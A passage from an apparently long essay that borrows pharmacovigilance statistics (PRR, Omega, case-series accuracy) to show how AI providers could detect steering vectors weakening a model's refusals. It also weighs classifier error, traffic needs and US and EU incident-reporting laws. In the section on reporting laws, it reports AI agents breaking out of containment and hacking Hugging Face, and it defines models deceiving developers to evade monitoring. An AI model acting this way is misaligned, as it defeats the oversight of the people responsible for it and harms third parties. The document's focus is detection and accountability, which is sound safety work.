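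Readers also have to check which formula a researcher used. *Mining and analysis of drug-induced shock adverse reactions* (2025) uses the name Omega for an adjusted odds ratio with a cutoff of 1, not 0.

### Why a signal isn't proof

These databases don't count the people who took a drug without a problem. A PRR of 31.5 therefore means that muscle breakdown makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, not that the drug makes it 31.5 times as likely. The ratio can also rise because a drug causes few other complaints, or because a warning has prompted doctors to look for the event in question.

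Many cases never reach the database because someone has to suspect the drug and choose to report it. Interactions are easier to miss than ordinary side effects because reports often leave out the patient's other medicines. A report on cerivastatin that didn't mention gemfibrozil would add to the count for cerivastatin alone, making the combination look less unusual.

Patients who take two drugs may be sicker than those who take one. *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors* (2026) describes pair signals as particularly vulnerable to such confounding, and requires Omega and three other measures to agree before accepting a signal. *A multi-database pharmacovigilance study reveals distinctive immunosuppressive and opportunistic infection disproportionality signals* (2026) requires agreement only between Omega and either the PRR or the ROR, so the two studies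 could classify the same pair differently.

Studies that compare the measures give some support to Omega. *A Simulation-based Comparison of Drug-drug Interaction Signal Detection Methods* tested six methods on simulated data, and Omega and a chi-square method did best. *Exploratory assessment of bleeding risk associated with concurrent use of Anti-VEGF agents* (2026) describes Omega as the most conservative measure in an earlier comparison. But measured accuracy on real data depends partly on which known interactions researchers test against. *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* (Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed, 2023) examines how much that choice matters.

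The clearest recent accuracy figures come from searches of health records for the side effects of single drugs, rather than interactions. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (2026) used four databases to compare the same patients during periods on and off a drug. When a signal in any one database counted as a detection, the method found 88% of the real side effects but correctly cleared only 41% of the harmless drug–event pairs. When all four databases had to agree, it found 13% and cleared 90%.

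Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 possible side effects, of which 10 are real. The loose rule would find about 9 of them, along with 584 false alarms. The strict rule would find one, along with 99 false alarms. Side effects of drug combinations are probably harder to detect, because fewer patients take any given pair. Even for single drugs, *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (2025) had enough patients to test only 72 of 162 drug–event pairs in a large British database.

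### From a signal to a decision

Reviewers investigate a signal by reading the individual reports. They check whether the harm began after the patient started the second drug, whether it ended when the patient stopped taking one of the drugs, and whether something else could explain it. They also look for a plausible mechanism and for evidence from other sources, such as health records or an interaction study. For example, a three-day pharmacokinetic study provided evidence of an interaction between cerivastatin and gemfibrozil.

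If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator can seek a label change, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order one. Withdrawal becomes more likely when warnings fail or safer alternatives exist, as with terfenadine and mibefradil.

Information about known interactions can still fail to reach doctors. The Vanderbilt project searched 160,321 scientific articles and identified 111 drug interactions tied to severe reactions. It then checked them against the records of more than 3.4 million patients. The records confirmed nine interactions that were missing from DrugBank, a database that health care providers use to check prescriptions. One was between methadone and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which together may dangerously slow breathing.

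### What a provider can measure

A company that serves a steered model can avoid some of these problems. Its servers record which replies were steered, with which vector and at what strength, so it knows the total number of steered replies, the kind of denominator that FAERS lacks. It can also leave a randomly chosen share of its traffic unsteered. The steered and unsteered groups should then contain similar users and requests, which removes most confounding.

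Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single replies because it keeps each conversation in one group. Customers who need JSON can get a written instruction instead of the vector, as in the release test.

The provider can also replay a fixed set of harmful prompts every day. A sudden change in the results would reveal a software update that altered the steering strength or the model. The fixed prompts would not reveal a new jailbreak, so the provider still has to watch real traffic.

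Spontaneous reports are much less useful for steered models than for drugs. A patient with muscle pain has a reason to report it, but a user who asked for instructions to make a weapon and got them does not. Users do complain about false refusals, so a provider that relied on complaints would mostly hear that its model refuses too much, and might steer it further towards compliance.

The provider needs a classifier to find harmful answers. The basic comparison needs only the number of replies and the number of flagged replies in each group, so the provider doesn't have to keep every conversation. The classifier can check each reply immediately, and the provider can store only the verdict and the steering configuration. This protects privacy, but nobody can check the classifier for mistakes later or rescore the replies when a better classifier becomes available. Keeping a small random sample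 of conversations for a short time, with strict limits on who can read it, would be a reasonable compromise if users know about it.

### How much traffic it takes

Suppose that 0.1% of replies are harmful without steering and 0.2% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the provider needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 18,500

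replies in each group, where *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.002. It would expect about 19 harmful answers in one group and 37 in the other. If only 5% of the traffic is unsteered, the total rises from 37,000 to about 137,000 replies. A service that writes a million replies a day would collect that many in a few hours, but one that writes 1,000 a day would need four and a half months.

These numbers assume a perfect classifier. The next table shows what happens with a worse one, when the two groups are of equal size.

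| Classifier | Replies flagged, unsteered → steered | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10% → 0.20% | 18,500 |
| Misses 20% of harmful replies | 0.08% → 0.16% | 23,200 |
| Also flags 0.1% of harmless replies | 0.18% → 0.26% | 42,500 |
| Also flags 0.5% of harmless replies | 0.58% → 0.66% | 120,000 |

False alarms are a bigger problem than misses because harmless replies are much more common than harmful ones. With the classifier in the last row, about 86% of the flags on unsteered replies would be false alarms.

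More traffic won't correct the error if the classifier's accuracy depends on the steering. Suppose harmful answers rise from 0.1% of replies in ordinary prose to 0.2% in JSON, and the classifier misses 20% of the harmful answers in prose but 60% of those in JSON. It would then flag 0.08% of replies in both groups, and the provider would not see the doubling. The provider therefore needs people to check samples from each group, including replies that the classifier passed.

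Harmful answers also come in clusters, because a user who finds a working jailbreak tends to use it repeatedly. If these answers arrive in batches of ten from the same account, the provider needs roughly ten times as much traffic to detect the same effect. A provider that ran a fresh test at the 5% level every day would also get about 18 false alarms a year, so it should use a stricter cutoff or a method designed for continuous monitoring.

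The share of users who seek harm also affects detection. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the JSON vector's 11.5-point increase on Llama-2-7B-Chat would raise the rate across all traffic by only 0.0115 points, which is far harder to detect than the rise in this example. A provider that can recognise harmful requests should compare the groups on those requests alone, although its filter may also miss well-disguised ones.

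If a provider lets customers combine vectors, it can use a measure like Omega to search its logs for dangerous pairs. It would calculate the expected number from actual use of each vector instead of from voluntary reports. Because customers choose their own vectors, the provider would have to confirm any signal by running the pair on fixed prompts.

### Would a loss of refusals be reportable?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some AI companies to report incidents. The table is based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act.

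| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What | Critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents |
| When | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

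The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The two state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and a higher attack success rate doesn't fit any of them by itself:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury. Steering doesn't change the weights, and the developer has authorised it.
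- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A steered model that helped someone carry out a biological attack on that scale would qualify, but an answer that nobody acted on would not.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A model that answers a user's request is hardly out of control in the ordinary sense.
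- A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A vector that weakens refusal involves no such deception.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that the state said this didn't meet the reporting threshold. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

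Many steered models fall outside the state laws. A company that adds a vector to someone else's open-weight model hasn't trained a frontier model, so it has no duty to report. For developers that are covered, that duty may matter less than the requirement to publish a transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers have to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial, and one of them could choose to count steering vectors.

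The EU's threshold is lower. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists the outcomes that make an incident serious, including death or serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The harm can be indirect, so an answer that helped a user injure someone might be reportable, but a rise in harmful answers that had not yet hurt anyone probably would not be. Some uncertainty remains because the draft guidance covers high-risk AI systems and not the separate duty in Article 55 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

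Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises its rules on incidents. Companies that follow the Code have to watch outside sources such as media reports and research papers, and give users and other developers a clear way to report problems. They send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root-cause analysis, which could identify a steering vector.

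### Who would see the pattern?

Suppose ten companies steer the same open-weight model with similar vectors and each notices two suspicious cases. Together they have 20 cases, but no authority would necessarily see all of them. California, New York and the EU each receive their own reports, and cases below the reporting thresholds reach none of them. The state agencies can share what they receive, but the reports are exempt from public records laws. California will send anonymised totals to its legislature and governor each year from 2027, and New York will report similar totals to its own officials from 2028. Outside researchers can search FAERS, but they could not use these totals to compare steered and unsteered models.

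Even the agencies wouldn't get the necessary details from the state forms. The forms require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. They have no field for steering, so analysts couldn't sort the reports into the four groups that Omega uses.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's November 2026 recommendations, which are not law, would expand incident reports and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

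By analogy with drug safety, a useful rule would require a report when monitoring confirms that steering has raised the rate of harmful answers by more than the margin set before release, even if nobody has been hurt. The report would name the model version, layer and strength, give the rates with and without steering, and include a confidential copy of the vector. With only the vector's label, a regulator could group unrelated products together.
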